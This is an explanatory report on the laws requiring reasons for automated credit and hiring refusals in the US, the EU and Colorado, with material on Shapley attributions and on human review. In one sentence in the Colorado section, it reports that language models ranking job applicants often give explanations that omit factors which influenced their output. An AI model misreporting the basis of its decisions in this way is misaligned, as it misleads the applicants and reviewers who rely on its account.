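An applicant's rights under the FCRA also depend on where a record came from, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rental histories. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*, a lender must give notice if it relied on a consumer report or on information from another third party or a corporate affiliate. A lender would therefore have to give this notice if it relied on a rental history from a reporting agency or a landlord. It would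 not have to do so for a history the applicant uploaded herself, although it would still owe her its reasons under ECOA.

### From a score to a letter

Neither statute specifies how lenders should identify the principal factors in a refusal. The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable methods, both suited to scorecards. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The reasons are the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

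The two comparisons can rank an applicant's problems differently. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for her payment record and 10 for the length of her credit history. People who only just passed average 40 and 20, so compared with them, her payment record is the bigger problem (20 points short, against 10). All applicants average 45 and 50, so compared with them, the length of her history is the bigger problem (40 points short, against 25). She would be told about both factors if they were the only two, but when a lender scores ten factors and lists only four, the choice of comparison affects which ones she is told about.

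On a scorecard, where the points add up, an applicant's shortfall on each factor equals that factor's Shapley value when the comparison group is the reference population. Lenders that apply Shapley values to machine learning models have therefore extended the old method to models whose inputs interact. However, many of them compare refused applicants with everyone they approved, which is neither of the CFPB's two groups. Those lenders have to rely on another provision in the commentary, which accepts any method with "substantially similar" results but doesn't define how similar they must be.

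According to FinRegLab's guide, banks choose an attribution method and a reference population while developing a model. They also map every input to a reason an applicant could understand, and very few inputs map to more than one reason.

When the lender refuses someone, its software calculates the attributions, adds up those that share a reason, ranks the totals and keeps the top four or five. Before using the system on real applicants, the lender produces trial notices from its development data, and compliance or legal staff review them.

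FinRegLab's worked example concerns an applicant with serious card debts. These are his eight largest contributions:

| Input | Applicant's value | Shapley value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments on bank cards, last 30 days | 2 | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Late payments on store cards, last 30 days | 1 | 0.20 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Late payments on bank cards, last 90 days | 6 | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
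| Late payments on store cards, last 90 days | 3 | 0.15 | Recent card delinquencies |
| Credit utilisation today | 101% | 0.10 | Utilisation too high |
| Total unsecured credit | $124,058 | 0.10 | Unsecured balances too high |
| Bankruptcies, last five years | 1 | 0.10 | Recent bankruptcy |
| Average utilisation, last six months | 99% | 0.10 | Utilisation too high |

If the lender reported the four largest contributions without grouping related ones, all four reasons would concern late card payments, and the applicant would learn nothing about his balances, utilisation or bankruptcy. After grouping, late card payments contribute 0.7 in total, utilisation 0.2, and unsecured balances and the bankruptcy 0.1 each. The applicant then gets four different reasons, still ordered by how much each contributed.

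The lender then has to put the reasons into words. Some lenders tell the applicant that he is using too much of his available credit instead of citing "high credit utilization." Regulation B's list of sample reasons is decades old and very short. Some lenders have asked the CFPB for a longer list, while others fear that a standard list would discourage them from using new kinds of data. FinRegLab found that few lenders test their wording on customers, so most don't know whether applicants understand it.

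### Testing the reasons

A lender can check these notices with FinRegLab's replacement test, known as a perturbation test. In the worked example, the lender replaces the applicant's four late-payment figures with those of someone with no late payments. His predicted risk falls and the delinquency reason disappears from his notice. Utilisation is now the top reason, at 0.23, followed by unsecured balances at 0.12 and the bankruptcy at 0.11.

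The remaining contributions grew slightly, from 0.40 to 0.46 in total. They would have stayed the same if the effects of the inputs simply added up. If nothing outside the table changed, removing the late payments narrowed the gap between this applicant and the reference population by 0.64, compared with the 0.7 originally attributed to them. That difference is too small to change the ranking. A lender should worry if removing a reason narrows the gap by far less than that reason's total, because a lower-ranked reason might then have mattered more.

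FinRegLab treats the delinquency reason's disappearance as part of the evidence, but the fall in predicted risk is much better evidence. Once the applicant's late-payment figures match those of a typical approved borrower, the Shapley value for delinquency has almost no difference to measure. It would drop to around zero even if the lender had ranked that reason wrongly.

The test is also less reliable when problems tend to occur together. Someone who misses card payments often has growing balances too, and the lender leaves those balances unchanged when it removes the late payments. FinRegLab does not treat a good result as proof because of this overlap.

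The test also does not show what would have got the applicant his loan. Without the late payments, he would still score 0.46 worse than the borrowers the lender approved, and the lender might well refuse him again. To find out, the lender would have to compare his new score with the cut-off, as it would for a counterfactual explanation.

The test also won't reveal errors in the data. If the late payments belong to a stranger with a similar name, the model still relied on them, so they pass. The applicant is the person most likely to notice the mistake, but he can do so only if the notice mentions the late payments.

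### Reasons that are true but unhelpful

Grouping can hide this kind of mistake. In the worked example, store cards account for about half of the delinquency reason (0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35). Suppose a thief opened the store card in the applicant's name. The applicant knows he has missed payments on his bank cards, so a notice about late payments on "credit card accounts" looks right to him and he never discovers the false account. Separate reasons for bank cards and store cards would have alerted him, but they would also have taken two of the four places, leaving room for only one of his unsecured balances and his bankruptcy.

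Adding up contributions can also remove an important reason from the notice. Suppose a lender maps two inputs to a reason called "payment history". A recent default adds 0.30 to an applicant's risk and years of punctual mortgage payments subtract 0.25, for a total of 0.05. If four other reasons total 0.10 each, payment history drops off the notice, although the default counted against her more than anything else. That omission would be hard to reconcile with the ban on leaving out a principal reason. The lender could avoid it by checking for large individual contributions before adding them up.

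FinRegLab advises lenders to group inputs that measure the same underlying problem, such as average and maximum card balances, but warns that correlation alone doesn't justify grouping inputs. Inputs that combine data from different sources are also a problem, because the applicant may have to correct errors in different places. For example, a high debt-to-income ratio might come from a credit bureau's mistake about debts or a bank statement that understates income. Some lenders therefore avoid such ratios in their machine learning models, or tell the applicant which part of the ratio was the problem.

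Some factors, often including credit usage, raise risk when they are either too low or too high. If a lender always describes credit usage as "credit usage too high", the notice will be false for an applicant whose usage was too low. She might respond by using her cards even less, which would weaken her next application.

The lender could just write "credit usage", since the law doesn't require it to say in which direction a factor counted. That would be accurate, but most people would probably assume their usage was too high. A better solution is to use separate inputs for low and high usage, each with its own wording, provided the lender makes sure each applicant gets the right wording. A monotonic constraint would also solve the problem, but it would make the model somewhat less accurate.

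Lenders look for such inputs by plotting how the model's average prediction changes as one input rises. The average can hide applicants for whom the input has the opposite effect, so many lenders also plot the curve for individual applicants.

Applicants can't fix some of the true reasons for a refusal. A bankruptcy stays on a credit report for several years, a credit history takes time to build, and a small firm can't easily change its industry. A lender must disclose these reasons if they were principal ones, and can't replace them with something the applicant could work on, even to be helpful. These reasons are still of some use, because an applicant who has never been bankrupt will know that something is wrong, and one who has been won't waste effort on a minor problem.

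### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB has changed its public position on complex models more often than it has changed the rule on notices. Its early blog post *Innovation spotlight* emphasised how flexible the rules were. Lenders didn't have to explain how a factor related to creditworthiness or stick to the sample list of reasons, which could help them if a model relied on unexpected relationships. The post also listed questions the CFPB wanted to explore, including how accurate explanation methods were for complex models. It noted that the CFPB's two example methods for choosing reasons dated from 1982.

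The CFPB later added a warning that the post's description of the law was incomplete. The warning states that lenders may not use technology if they cannot give accurate reasons for the resulting decisions, and refers readers to Circular 2022-03, on credit decisions based on complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03, on the sample forms, mainly established that a lender cannot tick the nearest reason on the form if the real one is missing.

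On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The circulars had interpreted the law for the agencies that enforce it, so withdrawing them left the duties in the statute and Regulation B intact. ECOA still entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, even when the lender's model is hard to explain. The commentary still requires those reasons to describe factors the lender actually scored, so a lender cannot simply tick the closest reason on a checklist.

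The withdrawal matters more for what lenders can expect from the federal government. Lenders with opaque models no longer have a document in which the CFPB plainly states that complexity does not excuse inaccurate reasons, and they may reasonably guess that the agency has other priorities. But state officials can also act on inaccurate reasons, and one did so within two months of the withdrawal.

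### The Earnest settlement

Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million in a settlement that the state announced on 10 July 2025 (Massachusetts Attorney General, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The state alleged that Earnest had discriminated and had given inaccurate reasons for refusing credit. Earnest denied all the allegations and settled to avoid litigation, so no court has tested them.

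The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the text of the settlement, describes how Earnest allegedly gave applicants inaccurate reasons for refusal. When employees refused an application by hand, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Various versions of the menu left out some of the educational factors that Earnest's models used, such as the rank of the applicant's school or the type of degree. If the real reason wasn't on the menu, the employee picked another one.

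Earnest also used a model to generate reasons for refusals, but it sometimes produced nothing specific. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had refused the application, without any insight into how that model had reached its result. An employee in that position can look through the file for something that seems risky, but can't tell whether it affected the score.

These alleged failures had little to do with the details of Shapley values. A lender could calculate every input's contribution correctly and still send false reasons if its list of reasons lacked the right one. FinRegLab's procedure would guard against this at the mapping stage, because the lender must assign every input in the model to a reason before it sends any notices.

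One factor missing from the menu was the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it to score applications to refinance student loans until September 2017. According to the Attorney General, this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Legislators in 1976 had hoped that the duty to give reasons would discourage discrimination. Applicants might have complained if their notices had listed their college's default rate as a reason for refusal, but the notices didn't mention it.

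The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for such effects. Until 2018, its underwriters could override a model's recommendation at their discretion. Earnest had no written policy on when to do so and did not regularly record overrides. Earnest required staff to certify to the compliance officer that each new lending criterion met its fair lending policy, but the officer never received a certificate.

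The settlement requires Earnest to stop using school rank and the Cohort Default Rate, test its underwriting models every year for compliance with fair lending laws, and keep records of its lending decisions for four years. Earnest must also adopt methods to ensure that it uses "interpretable models", a term the settlement does not define. If the term means models a person can read directly, Massachusetts is requiring more of Earnest than federal law requires of lenders, since Regulation B doesn't restrict the kind of model they use.

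The settlement also requires Earnest to be able to validate each reason on every notice. FinRegLab's perturbation test uses a large sample of applicants to measure a system's overall reliability, but it doesn't establish whether the reasons on a particular notice are right. The test is automated, so Earnest could run it for every applicant it refuses, but the test's limits would apply to each notice. With a scorecard, an employee could confirm the reasons by adding up the points again.

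The money went to the state, and the Attorney General can decide whether to pass any of it on to consumers. People who received a wrong reason from Earnest were therefore not guaranteed compensation or even a corrected letter.

### The 2026 rule on discriminatory effects

The complaint about the Cohort Default Rate was partly about disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. The lender can defend such a practice by showing that it meets a legitimate business need that no less discriminatory method would meet equally well. Regulation B had recognised disparate impact claims since 1977 as the "effects test".

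The CFPB removed the effects test in a rule it issued on 22 April 2026, which took effect on 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA does not provide for the test. On the CFPB's reading, a lender breaks the law by using a neutral factor only if it designed or applied the factor as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. According to the National Consumer Law Center's analysis *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, the rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying and makes it very hard for commercial lenders to run special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups.

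The rule does not change the requirements for adverse action notices, so a lender that gave false reasons in the way Massachusetts alleged would still break federal law. But it does limit what an applicant can do about a refusal that is accurately explained. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and correctly tells her that her college's default rate was a principal reason. If the lender uses that rate because it predicts repayment, she has no federal claim under the new Regulation B, however much the factor disadvantages Black applicants.

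The CFPB bases the change on the statute's wording, which it reads as authorising claims only for intentional discrimination, so it concluded that it didn't need to consider the statute's purpose. Opponents answer that ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and that the Supreme Court used the same phrase when it recognised disparate impact in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The Senate committee cited that case when it explained ECOA in 1976.

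The opponents also point out that Congress considered bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination, and passed neither. Failed bills are weak evidence, because Congress drops bills for many reasons. The committee's reference to *Griggs* is harder to dismiss, though a judge who considers only a statute's text may give it little weight.

Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed one in Washington on 27 May. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) asks the court to strike down the whole rule. Besides the argument about the statute, the plaintiffs object that the CFPB allowed only 32 days for comments, analysed the costs and benefits badly, and acted under a director with no lawful authority. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*,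 reports the other suit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

Two of the plaintiffs in Washington are consultancies that test lenders' models for discrimination. They say they have lost work because lenders need less testing under the new rule. They have an interest in the outcome, but if they are right, lenders will know less about the effects of their own models than they did a year ago.

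Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). The Federal Reserve still sees a risk in the data that new models use. It warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies and lead to unfair lending, PYMNTS reported in November.

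For home loans, borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. For car loans, credit cards and student loans, they have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the CFPB's interpretation of ECOA. They can try the latter even if neither lawsuit strikes down the rule, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a credit decision with a disparate impact may be illegal there.

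## Explanation rights under European and Colorado law

American lenders must give rejected applicants reasons, whether a model or a loan officer made the decision, but this duty covers only credit decisions. European and Colorado laws cover many other decisions, including hiring, but their duty to explain depends on the use of automation.

### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

The GDPR lets a person ask a company for the data it holds about her. If the company makes significant decisions solely by automated means, Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers long disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of her own result. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of that argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

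A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. It relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells such assessments. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, the company went to court. It had already given CK some information, including a score and a statement that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, and it argued that trade secrecy protected the rest.

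Dun & Bradstreet lost in October 2019 but still supplied nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had already done enough, so CK took the city to court. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had calculated in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check its answer. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

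The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach her result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because she needs it to contest the decision. A company therefore can't satisfy the GDPR by providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It must let the person understand which of her data it used, even if its system is complex.

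The Court said an explanation could be enough if, for example, it told CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court left it to the Vienna court to decide whether this would be enough in her case. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain any difference between the favourable result it had reported to her and the assessment the phone operator used.

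A company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule, because the authority or court must weigh each case and the person should still learn something.

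These rights apply only when a decision is solely automated. The Court had already held in its SCHUFA judgment that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, so a refused customer can pursue the scoring company.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which people take part. It applies when a deploying company bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as a credit scoring or recruitment tool. The decision must have legal effects or affect a person in a similarly significant way, and that person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the company for a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of the decision and of the system's role in the decision-making procedure.

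The Act's recitals describe decisions based "mainly" on a system's output, which is narrower than the article's wording. A lender whose officers weigh a score against several other documents might therefore argue that it owes no explanation. That argument would be fairly weak, since recitals help courts interpret an article but can't override it.

Article 86 has three exceptions. It does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as power grids. It does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, restricts the right. It also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, so the GDPR will continue to govern many fully automated refusals. Article 86 has no exception of its own for trade secrets.

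On the best reading of the amended Act, nobody can use Article 86 before 2 December 2027. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in the chapter on enforcement and remedies, and the July amendment postponed parts of a different chapter. But the postponed parts include Article 6, which determines when a system listed in Annex III is high-risk, and therefore whether Article 86 covers it. An applicant could argue that the annex already lists credit scoring and recruitment, whatever the status of Article 6.

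The EU AI Act exempts older systems from its high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every system in use today, so a lender that keeps an old scoring model unchanged may owe no explanation under Article 86 for years after December 2027.

### Colorado's two notices

Colorado's SB 26-189 requires a company to tell people about an automated system before using it and again if the decision goes against them. Under the Colorado General Assembly's text, the first notice must state clearly and conspicuously that the company uses such a system in the decision and explain how to get more information. A prominent link beside an online application form is enough. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's new rules require more at this stage, including the categories of data that affect the output, the role people play in the decision, and how the company would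 decide if the applicant opted out of automation.

After an adverse outcome, the company has 30 days to send a fuller disclosure. An adverse outcome can be a refusal, or terms so much worse than other people's that the person effectively can't get the loan or flat. The company must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. It must explain how to request the system's name, version and developer, along with the types, categories and sources of personal data used. It must also explain the person's rights to correct wrong data and to seek human review.

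The statute doesn't expressly require reasons. An employer could write to an applicant that it had decided not to interview her, that software had scored her application, and that a recruiter had used the scores to draw up a shortlist. She would know what the software was for, but not what had lowered her score.

The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft the attorney general's office published on 11 August, would require companies to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome. Citing "internal standards" would be too vague, but citing an applicant's credit score and length of employment would be specific enough. If a reason rested on an inference, the company would have to identify the inference and the data behind it. It would also have to disclose any score on which a reason rested.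 In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a larger deposit and tells her that she scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, based on her rental history and credit score.

The draft would also require a company to explain the system's role by telling people the specific purpose for which it used the system and what any human reviewers and other systems contributed. For example, an employer might explain that an automated score counted as much as the human interviewers' scores. The draft's sample letters also state when the system was the sole basis for a decision.

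Under this draft, a company that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would be breaking the law. This would be a serious problem for employers that use language models to rank applications, because the explanations these models generate often omit factors that influenced their output.

*Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a briefing from the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the proposals as going well beyond the statute. The attorney general has a reasonable defence, because the legislature asked him to clarify these disclosures so that people receive "meaningful and understandable information". But the subjects it suggested for his rules were data, the system's role, examples for each sector and overlap with other laws, and it didn't mention reasons. If a court struck out the requirement to give reasons,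 a rejected applicant would get only a description of the software's role.

According to Crenshaw, who wrote the US Chamber of Commerce's comments, the duties in the October revision of the draft apply when a system materially influences a decision. The revision would presume such influence if the decision-maker reviewed the system's output about the person and the outcome was consistent with that output. The company could rebut this with evidence, for example that its employee had independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw objects that a trained reviewer may agree with the software for her own reasons. She may, but only the company has records of how she decided, so it seems fair to ask it to produce them.

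### A refused loan under each standard

Suppose a lender refuses a man a personal loan and sends him an American-style list of four reasons: recent late card payments, high use of his credit limits, large unsecured balances and a recent bankruptcy.

This list is concise and easy to understand, but if a bank in Vienna sent it after a fully automated refusal, it would probably fall short of the GDPR. The man would not learn which other data the bank had used, such as his income or address, how the four problems led to a refusal, or how different his finances would have had to be. The bank could fix most of this in a few sentences. It could tell him that it also used his income and time in his job, that it estimated his risk of default at 50% and lends only at 18% or below, and that without the late payments his risk would have been 25%, so it would still have refused. These statements must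 be true of the model the bank actually ran, so a bank that relies on an inaccurate feature attribution can break the rule even if its letter is clear.

Once Article 86 takes effect, the list's main fault under it would be omitting the system's role. The man can't tell whether a model refused him outright or gave a score to a loan officer, who then read his file and agreed. The four reasons probably cover much of what the Act calls the "main elements of the decision", but the Act doesn't define the phrase. A court might decide that the elements include the cut-off, or the fact that a recent bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal.

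In Denver, the list would contain more reasons than the statute expressly requires, but it would leave out the model's role, instructions for finding out about the system and its data sources, and an explanation of his rights. The lender would have to add all three, because the statute accepts a federal credit notice in place of a separate Colorado one only if the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements.

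The August draft is more lenient. It would let a lender use its federal notice without describing the model's role, provided the lender added the instructions and the explanation of rights. The American Financial Services Association (2026), a lenders' trade body, welcomed specific standards for when a federal notice is enough. If this exemption remains, the man will learn that the lender used an automated system, but he may not learn whether it made the decision or only informed a loan officer. That omission is hard to reconcile with the statute, and he would want to know the system's role before asking for human review.

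### A rejected job application

In an example from the Colorado draft, an employer uses an automated system to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Suppose the system ranks them on their CVs and an online test, and the woman in 31st place gets an email saying the employer has chosen other candidates. In most places, no law entitles her to the reasons for her rejection.

If nobody looked at the applicants below tenth place, the GDPR would give her much the same right as it gave CK. She would need to know that software ranked her, which data it used, and how the CV and the test counted, but the email leaves all of this out. A useful explanation might be that a test score of 80 instead of 65 would have put her in the top ten. The employer might object that this depends on the other candidates' results, which are their personal data. It could usually solve this by giving her the tenth-placed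 candidate's total without a name. If it still refused, it would have to submit the data to an authority or court, as it would with a trade secret.

If a recruiter considered every application as well as the ranking, the decision might not count as solely automated. The applicant would then have to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, from December 2027 at the earliest. If she asked, the employer would have to explain how the recruiter used the ranking and the main elements of the decision to reject her. She would be unlikely to know to ask unless she knew about the system, and another provision of the Act, which also starts in December 2027, requires the employer to tell her that it is using one.

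In Colorado, the employer would have to tell her about the software before using it and again within 30 days of rejecting her. The email leaves out the system's role, how to find out more, and her rights, all of which the statute requires. It also leaves out what the August draft would add: the principal reasons, her score if that was one of them, and any inferences behind them. In another of the draft's examples, an employer rejects another applicant because of her socioeconomic status, inferred from her employment history and where she lives, and must tell her so. Few employers would want to give that explanation, and some might stop using the factor to avoid it. American legislators hoped for the same effect in 1976, when they required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit.

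The draft has a large gap, however, when the software uses a report from a consumer reporting agency. The employer could then send the notice that federal law requires for such reports and add only the instructions and the explanation of rights. The federal notice names the agency and tells the applicant how to dispute the report, but it doesn't have to explain why the employer rejected her. In the example with 87 applicants, all 77 who don't get an interview receive this notice, and they could know less than people rejected by an employer that never bought a report.

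### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies worry that explanations will expose their models to competitors and help dishonest applicants. Under Colorado's October draft, a person who requested her data could see the final score, rank or prediction about her. Crenshaw argues that people could use these scores to reverse-engineer a model, and wants companies to disclose only the categories of data behind a score. The draft would also make companies name their data sources, including individual brokers, courts and employers. Crenshaw wants companies to disclose only categories of sources, because a company with many suppliers may be unable to trace every source, and naming sources could reveal trade secrets or help fraudsters.

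The point about tracing is reasonable, especially where a broker bought its data from another broker. Crenshaw's argument from the statute is weaker. The statute requires disclosure of the "types, categories, and sources" of personal data, and he argues that categories would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. But categories and sources have different uses. An applicant can learn from the category that the company looked at criminal records, and she can use the source to find out which court's file to correct.

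One applicant's score reveals very little about a model, but applicants who combine their scores can learn much more. If the model multiplied ten inputs by fixed weights and added a constant, eleven applicants who pooled their exact inputs and scores could usually work out the weights and the constant. A model made of several hundred decision trees would take far more cases, though a loan broker with thousands of customers might have enough. Counterfactual explanations can also reveal where the cut-off lies. A list of four reasons without numbers reveals much less, and American lenders have sent out such reasons for half a century while continuing to compete on their scoring models.

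The risk that people will game a decision after an explanation depends on which input it discloses. A borrower who learns that his card balances are too high can pay them down, which makes him a better risk. A job applicant who learns that software scores CVs higher for the phrase "project management" can add it to hers without having managed a project. Employers therefore have more reason than lenders to withhold some details, since lenders can check much of what they use against credit records. But if a few added words can change a ranking, the employer should also doubt how well the software measures ability. Colorado's statute already lets companies withhold information that would compromise fraud prevention programmes required by law.

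On the other side, the Court of Justice of the European Union reasoned that people can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. CK's case supports this. The contradiction came to light because Dun & Bradstreet had given her a score that didn't fit the refusal. If she had received only the categories of data behind the score, as Crenshaw proposes for Colorado, she would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Consumer groups think Colorado's draft is already too generous to companies. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified in October that many of its provisions would let companies continue to avoid responsibility.

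The GDPR and Colorado's statute also differ over who judges a trade secret claim. In Colorado, a company may withhold a trade secret if it tells the applicant it has done so. The August draft would make vendors cite their legal grounds for withholding information and give the deploying company enough to comply in some other form. An applicant who doubts the claim can complain to the attorney general, but the statute gives her no right to sue.

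The European procedure is better in principle because a court can compare the explanation with the real model while keeping the formula from competitors, and the applicant doesn't have to understand the formula. But few people will go through that procedure for a small contract. An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and more than five years later, after the Court of Justice had ruled, CK still had to return to a court in Vienna to find out what the company had to tell her.

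## What makes human review meaningful

An explanation is of little use to a refused applicant unless someone at the company can act on her objection. Companies often say that people review their systems' decisions, but this can mean anything from a loan officer reading every file to an auditor checking a few dozen a month. Human review is meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome.

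### Where review fits in the workflow

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications a day. Its software approves the 6,000 applicants who score above 680, refuses the 2,800 who score below 600, and refers the remaining 1,200 to loan officers. The officers review the cases where the model's predictions are least certain, but some of the worst mistakes may be among the automatic decisions. If an applicant's credit record wrongly includes a stranger's unpaid bills and her score falls to 520, the software refuses her without an officer seeing her file.

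A company can instead have someone review every case before the decision takes effect, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. For example, an employer with 87 applicants could ask a recruiter to read every CV alongside the software's ranking. If she reads only the top ten, she reviews none of the applicants the software rejected.

Sampling means checking some decisions afterwards. For example, a home insurer that pays small claims automatically might have an adjuster re-examine one in ten each month. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considers review most consequential when it happens before a decision takes effect. But its *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) accepts that companies with very large caseloads may have to sample.

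Sampling can reveal a pattern of errors, but it helps few people directly. If our lender wrongly refuses 28 of its 2,800 low-scoring applicants and checks a tenth of the refusals, a perfect checker would find about three of the 28 errors. The other 25 applicants will benefit only if the lender works out what went wrong and searches for similar cases. Lenders have particular reason to sample refusals, because they eventually learn about bad approvals when borrowers default but don't see what a wrongly refused applicant would have repaid.

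Review on appeal starts when the affected person asks for it. If software rejects a homeowner's storm damage claim, the homeowner can send photographs that the software never had. Appeals can bring in new evidence, which reviewing a sample of decisions usually doesn't, but they depend on people knowing they can appeal and suspecting something is wrong.

### The legal tests

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. A company may make them only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person affected explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let that person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. The article doesn't apply if a human reviewer takes a real part in the decision, so companies have an incentive to add one.

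The Court of Justice made this way out much narrower in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared information and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain how the score was calculated and SCHUFA would have had no duty to.

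The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a lender whose officers follow the score in four cases out of five can't be sure whether Article 22 applies.

The table compares this test with the three others.

| Element | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Colorado | California |
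|---|---|---|---|---|
| When review matters | Before the decision, to avoid the article; afterwards, as a right | Throughout the system's use | After an adverse outcome, on request | Before the decision, to avoid the rules; afterwards, as one way to comply |
| Authority | Can change the outcome | Can disregard or override an output and stop the system | Can approve, modify or override the decision | Can make or change the decision |
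| Information | Not specified | Enough to interpret outputs and know the system's limits | Primary evidence, plus the system's purpose, limits, types of input and principal factors | The output and any other relevant information |
| Competence | Competent to change the outcome | Competent, trained and supported | Trained for the review | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
| Independence from the output | Must not draw strongly on the score | Able to remain aware of automation bias | Must not default to the output | Must base the decision on their own analysis |

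The GDPR's wording on human involvement is brief. The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains that the requirements for reviewers to have authority and competence come from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators.

Under Article 14 of the AI Act, vendors must design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 26, companies that use the systems must assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Both articles are due to start in December 2027, and neither requires a person to review each credit or hiring decision. A lender might comply by having a few officers monitor thousands of automated refusals for problems, provided this was proportionate to the risks.

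Article 14 also requires vendors to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it properly. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that this duty should not fall on vendors alone. The vendor controls the screen and the instructions, but the deploying company sets the workload and working conditions, which also cause the bias. They also fear that vendors will simply print a warning to meet the duty. They argue that the article should require measures that reduce the bias, although measures that go too far could make reviewers reject good outputs.

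California uses its test to decide whether its rules apply. Zweifel-Keegan explains that software falls outside the regulations if a recruiter knows how to interpret its ranking, analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to decide otherwise. If she doesn't meet all three conditions, the employer must generally let applicants opt out of automation or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. One exception is hiring software that only assesses applicants' ability to do the job, as long as it works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

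Colorado's right to review arises after the decision. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) confirm in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the signed act requires the reviewer to consider primary evidence and not to default to the system's output. For a loan, primary evidence would include payslips and bank statements. This requirement is the most demanding of the four tests on what a reviewer must look at, because an officer who reads only the score and the reasons for it has seen no primary evidence.

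The Colorado Department of Law proposed more detailed requirements in its August draft. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Automated decision-making technology could not assist in the review. Managers could not steer the reviewer's decision, and the company would have to protect her from retaliation. But a lender needs its reviewers to apply the same lending policy, and the draft doesn't explain how to distinguish setting that policy from steering a decision.

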